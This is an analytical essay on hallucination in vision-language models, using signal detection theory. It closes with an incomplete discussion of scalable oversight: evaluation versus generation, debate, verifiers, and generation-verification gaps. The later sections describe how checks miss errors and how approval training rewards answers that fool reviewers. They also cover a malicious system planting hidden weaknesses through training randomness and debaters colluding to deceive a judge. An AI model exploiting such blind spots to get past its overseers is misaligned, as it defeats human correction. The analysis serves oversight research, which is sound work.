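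A test that is closer to writing may better predict how faithfully a model writes. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes LongHalQA, in which models choose between long descriptions or between ways of continuing one. The survey reports that LongHalQA ranks models in largely the same order as free generation does. Choosing a continuation is still a kind of checking, but the model works from a long text, as it does when it writes.

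### A study that could settle it

A better study would need more models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation $\rho$ at the usual 5% level, it needs about

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(\rho)}\right)^2$$

This comes to about 30 models for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for one of 0.3. The models should also be reasonably unrelated. REVAL's 26 models include four versions of InstructBLIP, three of MiniGPT-4 and three of BLIP-2, which share so many parts that these 10 provide less evidence than 10 unrelated models would.

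Both tasks should use the same images and claims. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) covers half of this design. It had models describe the images that POPE uses, then used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each object from POPE's questions appeared in the description. Adding the models' ordinary yes/no answers would complete the comparison. The absent objects should include ones that the models hallucinated in their descriptions, since a good model may never hallucinate many of the ones in POPE. People should check all the labels.

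Each model should write descriptions of at least two fixed lengths. This would separate the effect of length from differences between models and give more than one pair of hit and false-alarm rates for descriptions. For the questions, the probability a model assigns to "yes" would give an ROC curve. The researchers could then estimate the slopes and report sensitivity and criterion for each task without assuming equal spreads. They should also report the share of false objects in each description, because $d'$ for descriptions counts an omission as a denial.

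If the two sensitivities correlate strongly while the usual scores do not, the mismatch comes mostly from criteria, lengths and labels. If the sensitivities correlate weakly even for the same claims at the same length, skill at answering questions is a poor guide to faithful description. Thirty models could still be too few to show how strong the relation is, since an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.73.

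## Are free descriptions worse because of a second ability or a harder task?

A model that judges claims well but writes false ones may have two abilities, one better than the other, or it may have a single ability and face a harder task when it writes. To answer a yes/no question, it has to judge only one candidate answer, but to write the answer itself, it must pick the right one from among all the wrong ones. Some gap between checking and writing is therefore inevitable, and the gap is evidence of a second ability only if it is larger than the extra candidates alone would cause.

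### Picking the best of many candidates

Signal detection theory can predict the size of that gap. Suppose a model has evidence for every possible answer, of the same quality as the evidence it would use to answer yes or no about that answer alone. Put zero at the average for wrong answers, so that the evidence for the right answer is $d'$ higher on average, and let all of it vary with a standard deviation of 1. The model names whichever of $m$ candidates has the most evidence. If the right answer's evidence is $x$, one wrong candidate falls short of it with probability $\Phi(x)$, and all $m-1$ of them do with probability $\Phi(x)^{m-1}$. Averaging over the possible values of $x$ gives the accuracy:

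$$P_c = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \phi(x-d')\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

Here $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve. Psychologists use this formula for forced-choice tasks, in which people pick one of several alternatives. For example, *Does stochastic resonance improve performance for individuals with higher autism-spectrum quotient?* adapts it to detecting faint signals in noise. The formula has no criterion term, because a general readiness to say yes raises every candidate equally.

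| Task | $d' = 1$ | $d' = 2$ | $d' = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced yes/no questions, neutral criterion | 69% | 84% | 93% |
| Best of 2 candidates | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| Best of 10 | 34% | 67% | 90% |
| Best of 30 | 18% | 49% | 81% |
| Best of 100 | 8% | 32% | 68% |

GPT 5.4 judged basketball scores with a $d'$ of about 2 and produced the right score for half of the games. A single ability would explain both results if producing a score meant choosing among about thirty candidates. This does not confirm a single ability, since thirty is just the number that makes the formula fit.

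Nobody knows the real number of candidates. A basketball score is two numbers that can each take dozens of values, so well over a thousand scores are possible. With 1,000 equally plausible candidates, a $d'$ of 2 would give an accuracy of only 12%. GPT 5.4 did much better, so most of the possible scores can't have been plausible candidates.

Wrong candidates do differ in how tempting they are. Davidson and colleagues note that "Banana" is much easier to reject than "London" as the capital of France. *Estimating measures of latent variables from m-alternative forced choice responses* gives a general formula in which each wrong candidate has its own distribution:

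$$P_c = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f_C(x) \prod_{k=1}^{m-1} F_k(x)\,dx$$

Here $f_C$ gives the distribution of the evidence for the right answer, and $F_k(x)$ is the probability that wrong candidate $k$ has less evidence than $x$. Two or three strong wrong candidates can lower accuracy more than hundreds of weak ones. Unequal spreads also affect accuracy, but it still falls quickly as alternatives are added. In an example in *A method to integrate and classify normal distributions*, accuracy falls from 74% with two alternatives to 64% with three and 58% with four.

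The calculation also assumes the same $d'$ for every game, but GPT 5.4 probably has good information about some games and almost none about others. Suppose it judged claims perfectly for the half of the games whose scores it could produce. It would have to accept 60% of true scores and 24% of false ones in the other half to match the overall rates of 80% and 12%. Those rates give a $d'$ of about 1 for that half, which is enough to beat chance on a yes/no question but far too low to pick the right score from a hundred.

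Writing an answer can also take several steps. If a model got each team's points right 71% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get both right only about half the time.

### When the real objects run out

A description differs from a basketball score because it has many right answers and the model can stop when it likes. The same reasoning still applies. Imagine a model that names objects in order of their evidence, strongest first, for a photograph that contains five of the 80 COCO classes. With a $d'$ of 3, the averages would be:

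| Evidence for the object | Real objects named | False objects named | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 4% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 28% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 62% |

This imaginary model has no language habits and never reads what it has written. Its errors still come late, because it names the obvious objects first, and most of the objects left to choose from are absent. So finding more errors late in a description is weak evidence that the earlier text causes them.

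In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues show such a concentration in InstructBLIP captions that people annotated segment by segment. They suggest that either early errors lead to later ones or the model is following a template. LLaVA-1.5, for example, tends to open with "This image features" and to start a later paragraph with "In addition to", even when the picture has little more to describe.

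*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* tests whether length itself causes hallucinations. Zheng, Qian and colleagues put two true sentences about the image into the prompt and asked the model to describe other details. In another test, they cropped the image to about a third of its area. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the response. The researchers conclude that the model invents details when it has no recognised details left to describe but still has to write a complete and coherent answer.

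Their results rule out a simple effect of word count, but they could occur without any influence from language. Both changes leave fewer real objects to mention, so the imaginary model above would also make its errors sooner.

Training can also change how much errors rise with length. Han and colleagues trained LLaVA-NeXT on contradictions between its descriptions and its yes/no answers. The trained model's responses at 80% of the maximum length had a lower hallucination rate than the original model's at 40%, and it still covered about as many of the annotated objects. It may have learned to write longer responses by adding details about objects it had identified with high confidence.

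Text-only models show a similar pattern. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that answer length alone often detects hallucinations as well as more sophisticated methods. Wrong answers from Mistral tended to be longer than right ones. This could be because errors multiply as the model keeps its answer coherent, but harder questions may also get longer answers.

### What the surrounding text adds

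The text can cause errors of its own through language priors, the expectations about words that a model has learned from reading. After "a kitchen with a stove and a", the word "refrigerator" is likely whatever the picture contains. An ideal observer would add this expectation to the evidence from the image:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{present}\mid\text{image, text})}{P(\text{absent}\mid\text{image, text})} = \ln\frac{P(\text{present}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{absent}\mid\text{text})} + \ln\frac{P(\text{image}\mid\text{present, text})}{P(\text{image}\mid\text{absent, text})}$$

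The first term on the right is the language prior, which shifts the criterion for one particular word. If the text multiplies the odds of a refrigerator by four and $d'$ is 2, the threshold for naming one falls by $\ln 4 / 2$, about 0.7. This is often useful, since most kitchens do have refrigerators. It does harm when the model gives the prior too much weight or when the text behind it is false. Once a caption has mentioned a dining table that isn't there, the model becomes more likely to mention chairs and plates too, so an early error can lead to later ones. The false descriptions that Zhong and colleagues planted in conversations had the same kind of effect.

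Language priors can also look like a loss of sensitivity. They favour some absent objects much more than others, which adds variation that has nothing to do with the image. If this variation has a standard deviation of $s$, on the scale where the evidence varies by 1, then sensitivity measured across many objects falls to

$$d'_{\text{measured}} = \frac{d'}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

With $s = 1$, a $d'$ of 2 would appear as 1.4, although the model sees each picture as well as before.

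Sun and colleagues looked for signs of language priors in 500 descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used a language model to extract the objects from each description, then asked LLaVA, with the image in view, whether each object was present. It answered "No" for about 10% of the objects it had named. The researchers also combined the scores of three object-detection programs to estimate the probability that each object was present. This probability tended to be lower for the objects that LLaVA denied, so its second answers were generally better. They conclude that some hallucinations come from language priors rather than from misreading the image.

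The denials do show that the evidence changed between writing and answering. By the earlier estimates, LLaVA-1.5 mentions about 1% of absent classes in its descriptions but affirms about 2% when asked about each, so its threshold for writing is, if anything, stricter. If the evidence were the same in both tasks, the model would affirm nearly everything it had written.

But the evidence could also change for reasons other than language. An object gets into a description partly because the model's evidence for it happened to be high. When a different prompt makes the model evaluate the object again, the evidence will on average be lower, an effect known as regression to the mean. The model would then deny some of the objects it had described even if language had no influence. Those would mostly be weakly supported objects, as they were in this study.

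Some of the denials were probably also mistakes. When Minghui Chen and colleagues deleted whatever LLaVA-1.5 denied, the model rejected about 55 false objects per 1,000 mentions. If these descriptions were similar, the other 45 or so denials per 1,000 were of real objects. The comparison is rough because Sun and colleagues did not limit themselves to the 80 COCO classes.

They also measured the image's influence directly. For one picture, they fed LLaVA its own caption without the image and compared its predictions for each word with the original ones. Many of the probabilities hardly changed, and the image affected them most near the start of a sentence.

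This result rests on a single picture, and it has an innocent explanation for many of the words, which can be easy to predict from the text and still be true. Words such as "of" and "the" follow from grammar. The caption also already contains information from the image, so a model that reads "a man in a wetsuit riding a" can predict "surfboard" without seeing a surfboard.

### Detectors that read a model's internal signals

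Another way to compare the two tasks is to look at what happens inside the model when it makes an error. Researchers have built detectors that score each word or answer for signs of hallucination, using the model's activations, its attention (how strongly it draws on each part of the input) or its output probabilities. If a detector trained on yes/no errors also works on captions, the two kinds of error share at least some of these signs.

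Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VIB-Probe*, tested this with detectors trained on POPE's popular questions. A simple classifier of the model's activations lost 32.4% of its performance when they applied it to M-HalDetect, the same collection of annotated captions that Sun and colleagues used. Their own detector lost less. It reads the outputs of all the model's attention heads, the components that decide which earlier words and image patches to draw on, and compresses them into a short summary. Training rewards the summary $z$ for predicting whether the answer is a hallucination ($y$) and penalises it for keeping other information about the input $v$:

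$$\min\; \beta\, I(v;z) - I(z;y)$$

where $I$ measures shared information and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The 32.4% figure overstates how poorly the detector transfers. For LLaVA-1.5, the simple classifier had an AUC of 95% when the researchers trained and tested it on POPE, but only 77% when they did both on M-HalDetect. Errors in captions are harder to detect even after training on captions, and this accounts for more than half of the drop. A detector trained on one-word answers can't have learned to rely on a word's position in a long text, so part of the signal seems to be common to both tasks, as one would expect if they share an ability.

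Detectors designed for captions often rely on position. Allison Chen and colleagues examined objects that LLaVA-1.5-13B mentioned in the fifth sentence of a caption or later. They removed the preceding sentences and measured how far each detector's hallucination score fell. They then repeated the test with uninformative text in place of those sentences, which kept the object in roughly the same position. Comparing the two score changes shows how much of the fall came from position alone. In a separate test, they kept the caption but replaced the image with a blank one.

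| Detector | What it measures | Share of the fall due to position | Performance with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CL | similarity between the word and parts of the image | 20% | just above chance |
| GLSim | the same, plus similarity to the prompt's last token | 67% | just above chance |
| SVAR | attention to the image | 93% | little change |
| PAS | attention to the text so far | 98% | little change |

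SVAR and PAS can thus work almost as well without the picture. When the researchers asked for the smallest objects first, hallucinations appeared earlier in the captions and the performance of both detectors fell to nearly chance. So a good score on ordinary captions is weak evidence that a detector detects conflicts between the text and the image.

The detectors based on activations and attention outperformed simple output probabilities on errors that the model still predicted with a blank image, but the two approaches did about equally well on errors that depended on the picture. Captions evidently contain at least two kinds of error. Combining all the detectors worked best, and for the same model it raised the AUC from 83% with position alone to 89%.

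For short answers, signs of an error are present before the model has written anything. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of eight models just after they had read the image and the question. The classifiers predicted whether the answer would contain a hallucination with an AUC of about 90% to 93% for seven of the eight models. The models had not started answering, so these errors can't come from their own earlier text.

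About two thirds of the questions were yes/no, and the study did not test captions. A classifier could also do fairly well by recognising which kinds of question are difficult. Hallucination rates ranged from 6% to 47% across subject areas. Questions about time and video had the highest rate, and within that area the average AUC was 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

In *Context-Aware Decoding for Faithful Vision-Language Generation*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2026) measured how much probability a model writing captions gave, at each layer, to the 40 or so words that would rank highest at the final layer. This probability built up in earlier layers for true words than for hallucinated ones. The delay for hallucinated words could come from weak evidence in the image as easily as from interference from the text.

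Their method for reducing hallucinations is more relevant. It saves the model's internal state $c$ from just before the first word and mixes it into the state $h$ at one layer as the model writes each later word:

$$\tilde h = (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,c$$

This lowered hallucination rates in three models. The saved state contains nothing that the model has written, so the improvement fits the idea that descriptions drift away from the image as the model writes. Alternatively, the saved state may mainly favour the most obvious objects, which are usually real.

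### Agreement between repeated answers

In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that how tightly LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL focused their attention on an image gave no indication of whether their answers were correct. Across 3,090 questions, the number of separate regions a model attended to had a correlation of 0.001 with whether its answer was correct. Attention was still necessary, since hiding the 30% of the image that received the most of it lowered accuracy by 8 points for LLaVA and 11 for PaliGemma.

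Agreement between answers was a better predictor of correctness. The researchers had each model answer the same question ten times with some randomness and measured how often the answers matched. Agreement had a 0.43 correlation with correctness, and when all ten answers matched, they were right 91% of the time. On POPE's adversarial questions, agreement had an AUC of 78% to 81%. A classifier trained on the model's activations did better for LLaVA (96%) and Qwen2-VL (97%), but worse for PaliGemma (74%).

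This is consistent with the model using a single ability to choose among candidates. Small random changes can alter its answer when several candidates are nearly tied, but not when one has much more evidence than the rest. In one counting question, a model gave "Four" a probability of 92% when the picture showed three baseball players. The researchers suggest that repeated sampling exposes such errors because the model alternates between "Four" and "Three".

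Only 90 of the 3,090 questions were open-ended, so these results provide little evidence about captions. The paper's table also lists identical classifier scores for POPE and the open-ended questions in all three models, which is probably a mistake.

Models often repeat the same error across captions of an image. Zheng and colleagues gave each of three models five different prompts per image and counted how often each hallucinated object recurred. Only about 30% of the hallucinated mentions were of objects that appeared in a single response. This figure makes hallucinations look more stable than they are, because an object that appears in all five responses counts five times. Among distinct hallucinated objects, between 46% and 68% must have appeared only once. Even so, a check that accepts whatever a model repeats would let many false objects through.

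### Pressure to give an answer

Prompts also affect how readily a model makes a claim at all. For *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) created 600 synthetic images, such as a blurred name badge or a clock without hands, in which the detail the prompts asked about was missing or illegible. They gave three open models five prompts for each image. For the badges, the mildest prompt asked whether the name was clearly visible, yes or no. The next was "Please attempt to transcribe the name printed on the badge." The strongest demanded the name immediately and "without refusal, explanation, or deviation."

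All three models invented far more details when a polite request replaced the yes/no question. As the wording grew stronger, they sometimes invented less. Qwen3-VL-8B invented less at the third level than at the second, Qwen2-VL-7B less at the fourth than at the third, and MiniCPM-V 2.6 less at the fifth. The researchers suggest that hostile wording can trigger refusals learned in safety training.

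The paper describes the task as the same at every level, but the largest jump came where the required answer changed from yes or no to a name or a time. In one example, the model answered "No" when asked whether the time on a watch was clearly visible, then read it as approximately 3:13 when asked to try. These answers don't quite contradict each other, because a person could also say the time wasn't clearly visible and still guess it.

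*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a follow-up, describes stronger tone as pushing models from abstaining towards committing to an answer. This is plausible, and in signal detection terms it would be a lower criterion. But every image in both studies lacks the requested detail, so the studies measure only false alarms, which could rise from either a lower criterion or poorer sensitivity. Adding images with legible badges and clocks would help distinguish the two, because a lower criterion would also make the models read more of the legible ones.

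The prompt "Describe this image in detail" puts similar but weaker pressure on the model, because it calls for more content without specifying how sure the model should be. A yes/no question doesn't create this pressure.

### Asking about the same claim with and without the text

An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the claim fixed and changing only what comes before it. The model would answer the same question, such as "Is there a refrigerator in the image?", in four situations:

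- with the image alone
- with the image and the model's own description up to the point where the object might come
- with the image and neutral sentences of the same length
- with the description and a blank image

The last of these measures the language prior by itself. The claims should include objects that the model did not write, because those it did write were already selected for high evidence. Some photographs should also share the same preceding text but differ in whether they contain a refrigerator. The language prior is then the same with and without the refrigerator, so any difference in the answers must come from the image.

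The researchers would record the probability of "yes" instead of the bare answer and set a separate threshold for each situation, so that the model always accepts the same share of false claims, say 10%. They would then compare hit rates, the shares of true claims accepted, to see whether the text changes how well the model can tell true claims from false ones. If the text only makes the model more likely to assert things, the hit rates will be equal. If it obscures the visual evidence, the hit rate will be lower with the model's own description than with the neutral sentences.

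The model should also choose the object that is in the picture from lists of 2, 10 and 30 candidates, with and without the preceding description. The false candidates should come from the same pool as the false claims in the yes/no questions. With a $d'$ of 2 on those questions, the formula predicts accuracies of 92%, 67% and 49%. If the model matches these figures, the larger number of candidates is enough to explain why producing an answer is harder. If it scores clearly lower without the preceding description, on candidates it judges well one at a time, that would be evidence for a second ability.

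## What this means for overseeing AI by checking its outputs

Several plans for keeping AI safe depend on work being easier to check than to produce. People want to use AI for work they couldn't do themselves, and someone has to check whether the results are good. If judging work takes less ability than doing it, a person or a weaker model can supervise a stronger model.

Jan Leike (2022), then working on alignment at OpenAI, defends this idea in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, under the heading "Evaluation is easier than generation". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Leike proposed building AI that does most of the alignment research while people focus on judging the results.

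### Why checking might be enough

Leike's first example of checking being easier than doing comes from computer science. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of them take far longer to solve than to check. He also notes that spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and that buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei adds Instagram, which took a team of engineers years to write, although anyone can quickly see whether the site is working.

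Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet review committees agree on 77% of their decisions to accept or reject. This agreement is less impressive given that two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Committees can also agree because they overlook the same flaw.

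Three proposals use AI to help the human judge. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike worked on, people train a model on simple assisting tasks that they can evaluate, then use its help to evaluate harder ones. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite sides and a judge decides from the transcript. They hope each debater will expose flaws in the other's argument that the judge would have missed. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, developed the third proposal, iterated amplification. He also described an idealised bureaucracy in which a person splits a question among several AIs, which split it further until each piece is small enough to answer directly.

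### Wentworth's objection and the replies

John Wentworth, also an alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the example of NP is close to circular, because NP problems are defined as those whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

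Commenters replied that an overseer doesn't have to judge every possible program. If a program's behaviour is unclear, the overseer can send it back and ask for a simpler one, or for a proof that it stops. This is a good answer as long as the overseer notices that the behaviour is unclear.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that people often don't notice faults. He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find faults he would have paid to avoid. Buyers don't know to look for these faults, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He thinks alignment research done by AI would go wrong in the same way, because the people who requested it wouldn't know what to look for.

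Defenders of delegation respond that this shows only that checking is hard, while their claim is that checking is easier than doing the work. They argue, for example, that someone who can't see what is wrong with a refrigerator couldn't have built a better one. This answers the objection if the alternative is for the overseer to do the work. But an overseer may also have to decide whether to use the work at all, and then the check has to be reliable enough for the stakes, no matter how hard the work would have been to do.

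The two sides also disagree about work designed to deceive. Wentworth argues that verifying that software is secure is harder than writing secure software. One commenter replied that a security flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, and that AI systems can point out flaws. Leike makes the same case in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where a second model suggests possible bugs and a person only has to decide whether each one is real.

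Both points are correct because they concern different claims. If $F(x)$ means that $x$ is a flaw in the work, the claims are

$$\exists x\, F(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall x\, \neg F(x)$$

One example is enough to prove that an output has a flaw, while proving that it has none requires a search through everything that could be one. A person can easily check a flaw that a helper names, but once the helper stops naming flaws, the person still has to decide whether to believe that none remain.

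A person can confirm that a picture contains a table by pointing to it, but to confirm that a model hallucinated the table, they have to check the whole picture.

Leike accepts much of the objection. He notes that a malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and that a reviewer who didn't know about this trick would miss the weakness. He also writes that if code isn't safe to run before reviewing it, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. His examples therefore support the principle better for ordinary work than for work by a system trying to get past the reviewer.

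### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured how well the same models could write an answer, judge whether an answer has flaws, and explain a flaw in words. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, a model described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the kingdom is in a video game.

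To put the three skills on one scale, the researchers had a model write two answers and kept one. For the discrimination score, they kept the answer that the discriminator judged less likely to have flaws. For the critique score, the model criticised each answer, people rated how serious the criticisms were, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw. They measured the gap by comparing the quality of the answers kept in each way with that of a single answer.

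For answers that are simply right or wrong, this gain has a simple form. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right and $A$ the discriminator's AUC. If the two answers are independent and all questions are equally hard, choosing matters only when exactly one is right, so

$$\text{gain} = 2a(1-a)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A discriminator with an AUC of 80% raises accuracy by 15 points when half the answers are right and by about 3 points when 95% are. The gain therefore depends on how good both the generator and the discriminator are.

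Both discriminating and critiquing improved on a single answer, except where a model couldn't do the task at all. Discriminating worked better than critiquing on summaries and a type of logic puzzle, while critiquing worked better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the gap did not shrink as the models got larger, so even the larger models seem to have detected flaws they didn't state. This matters for oversight because a person can check a stated flaw but can do little with a score alone.

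People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries that other people had written to mislead. Leike took this as strong evidence for his approach. However, people could do the task unaided in about ten minutes, some of the extra flaws were trivial, and the checkers themselves judged what counted as a flaw. The experiment shows that critiques draw people's attention to things they would have missed, but it is weaker evidence that critiques help with work people can't evaluate on their own.

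### Gains from filtering a model's answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap by what happens when one filters a generator's answers by a verifier's scores. If $J(f)$ is the average quality of the answers from generator $f$, and $f_g$ stands for the same answers after verifier $g$ has filtered them, then

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

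When quality means being right and the verifier simply answers yes or no, $J(f)$ is the base rate $\pi$ and $J(f_g)$ is the precision $P$ of the "yes" answers. In terms of the hit rate and false-alarm rate, the gap over a set of answers is

$$\mathrm{gap} = P - \pi = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)(H - FA)}{\pi H + (1-\pi)\,FA}$$

Filtering therefore helps whenever the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, but how much it helps depends heavily on the base rate. GPT 5.4 accepted 80% of correct basketball scores and 12% of altered ones. A verifier with those rates would give these results:

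| Answers that are right | Accepted answers that are right | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | 8 points |
| 50% | 87% | 37 points |
| 20% | 62% | 42 points |
| 5% | 26% | 21 points |

If one answer in twenty is right, the filter makes right answers five times as common, but about three in four of the answers it accepts are still wrong. People are likely to want help with tasks like this, where a system mostly fails and a success would be valuable. A large gap therefore doesn't guarantee that the accepted answers are safe to rely on.

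Song and colleagues used models from several families to generate 128 answers to each question, then had models score the answers. On school mathematics problems, the smallest models gained nothing from filtering their own answers, while larger ones gained a few points. For at least some scoring methods, the gain as a share of the possible improvement rose steadily with the computing power used to train the model. On trivia questions, even the Qwen-2 model that answered 41% correctly gained less than one point.

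A model may be unable to check answers to a task even when checking them is easy in principle. Checking a four-by-four sudoku grid is far easier than filling it in, and requires only looking for repeated numbers. Yet when Qwen-2 models' answers were filtered by checking, accuracy rose from about 9% to 26% for the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, and did not improve for the three smaller ones.

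Song and colleagues also had models check one another's outputs. The gap grew as the verifier became more capable and shrank as the generator did, because a better generator's errors are harder to detect. When a weaker system oversees a stronger one, the verifier is weak and the generator is strong, which is the combination where filtering helps least.

Another definition of the gap has the opposite meaning. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, generate $K$ answers to a question, have a verifier pick one and compute

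$$\text{Pass@}K - \text{success rate}$$

where Pass@$K$ is the share of questions with at least one right answer among the $K$, and the success rate is the share for which the verifier picks a right one. This measures what the verifier fails to find, so a perfect verifier has a gap of zero. By Song and colleagues' definition, a perfect verifier has the largest gap possible. Someone who reads that a method "increases the gap" has to know which definition the researchers used.

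### Errors that the verifier cannot see

The 12% false-alarm rate was measured on scores that researchers had altered. Like a POPE score, it doesn't show how well a verifier rejects errors made by the system it is checking, which is what an overseer needs to know.

The difference can be very large. The imaginary model from earlier, which picks the candidate with the most evidence out of 30 and has a sensitivity of $d' = 2$, accepts 16% of randomly chosen wrong candidates under a neutral criterion. But when the model itself gives a wrong answer, that answer had more evidence than all 29 other candidates, including the right one. If the model checks its answers using the same evidence, it accepts more than 99% of both the wrong and the right ones, so the check does almost nothing to separate them.

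A stricter criterion would only partly fix the check, because the AUC is 92% for randomly chosen wrong candidates but about 73% for the model's own errors. A second verifier with the same sensitivity, whose evidence varied independently of the model's, would accept 16% of those errors. Real checks fall between these extremes. For example, when LLaVA-1.5 checked its own captions, it accepted about 61% of the false objects.

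Selecting accepted answers makes matters worse if some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are right, and that the verifier accepts 80% of right answers. Of the 950 wrong answers, 874 have plain errors, which the verifier accepts 5% of the time, and 76 have hidden errors, which it accepts 90% of the time. Its overall false-alarm rate is again 12%. This is what happens if it checks the surviving answers repeatedly, with fresh random variation each time:

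| | Right answers | Plain errors | Hidden errors | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 50 | 874 | 76 | 5% |
| After one check | 40 | 44 | 68 | 26% |
| After two checks | 32 | 2 | 62 | 33% |
| After three checks | 26 | 0 | 55 | 32% |

The second check adds little to the share of right answers and the third slightly lowers it, because almost all the remaining errors are ones the verifier accepts more readily than the truth. These hidden errors made up 8% of the errors at the start and 97% after two checks. If all errors were equally easy to see, two checks would raise the share of right answers to about 70% and three to about 94%.

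Song and colleagues saw something like this when they had a model compare its answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The gain generally fell from round to round, and they suggest that answers that survive to later rounds are more likely to be ones the verifier overrates. When they retrained models on their own accepted answers, the gap dropped to nearly zero within two or three rounds of retraining. The models' answers also became less varied, and when given many attempts at a question, the models were less likely than before to get it right at least once.

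Using verdicts as feedback can have a similar effect. In the five-turn experiment in *Verification Mirage*, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers ended up wrong but accepted, depending on the image collection.

Training on a person's approval carries the same risk. Saunders and colleagues warn that a model may learn to write answers that look good to an evaluator but have systematic flaws. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that Leike's plan has this problem, because rewarding research for looking promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. This happens even without bad intent if some errors earn approval, because training makes whatever earned approval more common.

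Han and colleagues' training on contradictions made LLaVA-1.5's descriptions more faithful, as measured by AMBER's labels, which were not used in the training. A flawed verifier can therefore provide useful training for a while. It is not known how much training it takes before the harm from the verifier's errors outweighs the benefit, and detecting that point requires labels from outside the training loop.

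### Who does the checking

Using a model to check its own work takes little extra setup, and the checker has the same knowledge as the generator. But the experiments on medical images and captions showed that a model is especially likely to accept its own errors.

Using a different model as the checker removes that weakness, but two models can still miss the same errors. None of the 21 detectors that Saito and colleagues tested did much better than guessing on Gemini 3 Pro's captions. Many models learn from similar data, and some errors are hard to see.

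Combining verifiers helps to the extent that their mistakes differ. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined up to 33 models in a system called Weaver. Some were language models prompted to act as judges, and the others were reward models, which score answers for quality. The verifiers' accuracy differed by up to 37.5 points, so weighting their votes equally wasted information. Weaver estimates each verifier's reliability mainly from how often it agrees with the others, and uses correct labels for only 1% of the questions. With Llama 3.3 70B writing the answers, Weaver averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tests, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained specially for reasoning.

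Weaver's estimates assume that verifiers err independently once it is given whether an answer is right. If $m$ verifiers with the same hit and false-alarm rates all accept an answer, the assumption implies

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid \text{all accept})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid \text{all accept})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{H}{FA}\right)^m$$

Suppose one answer in twenty is right, and each verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones. If three verifiers with independent errors all accept an answer, the chance that it is right rises from 5% to 94%. If the three always gave the same verdict, the chance would be 26%, as with one verifier. Weaver's results show that its verifiers' errors differ enough to be useful on those tests, but not that the formula's high probabilities are justified for answers that all the verifiers accept, which an overseer would rely on most.

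In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) study overseers that are less capable than the systems they oversee. They had language models play four oversight games against each other and rated them on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. They estimated that an overseer whose general ability was 400 points below the system's would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games. These rates fall further for stronger systems.

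Debate had the best results because more capable judges did better in the main test, while more capable debaters did not get better at misleading them. That is encouraging, but a judge who chose between two sides at random would also be right half the time. Debate also requires the debaters to truly argue against each other, and Engels and colleagues note that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes earlier work with a similar result, in which weaker models could judge stronger ones in some conditions but failed when the capability gap became too large.

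A person with tools can use evidence that the generator didn't. They can run a program on new inputs, measure a distance in an image or inspect a room in person. For formal mathematics, the software Lean checks each step of a proof and doesn't share a language model's systematic errors. Saad-Falcon and colleagues call it a perfect verifier but note that it can't process every mathematical proof. A person still has to check that the formal statement means what was intended. Without such tools, people also overlook errors. In Saunders and colleagues' study, they found more flaws when they had critiques to read.

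### Breaking the work into small tests

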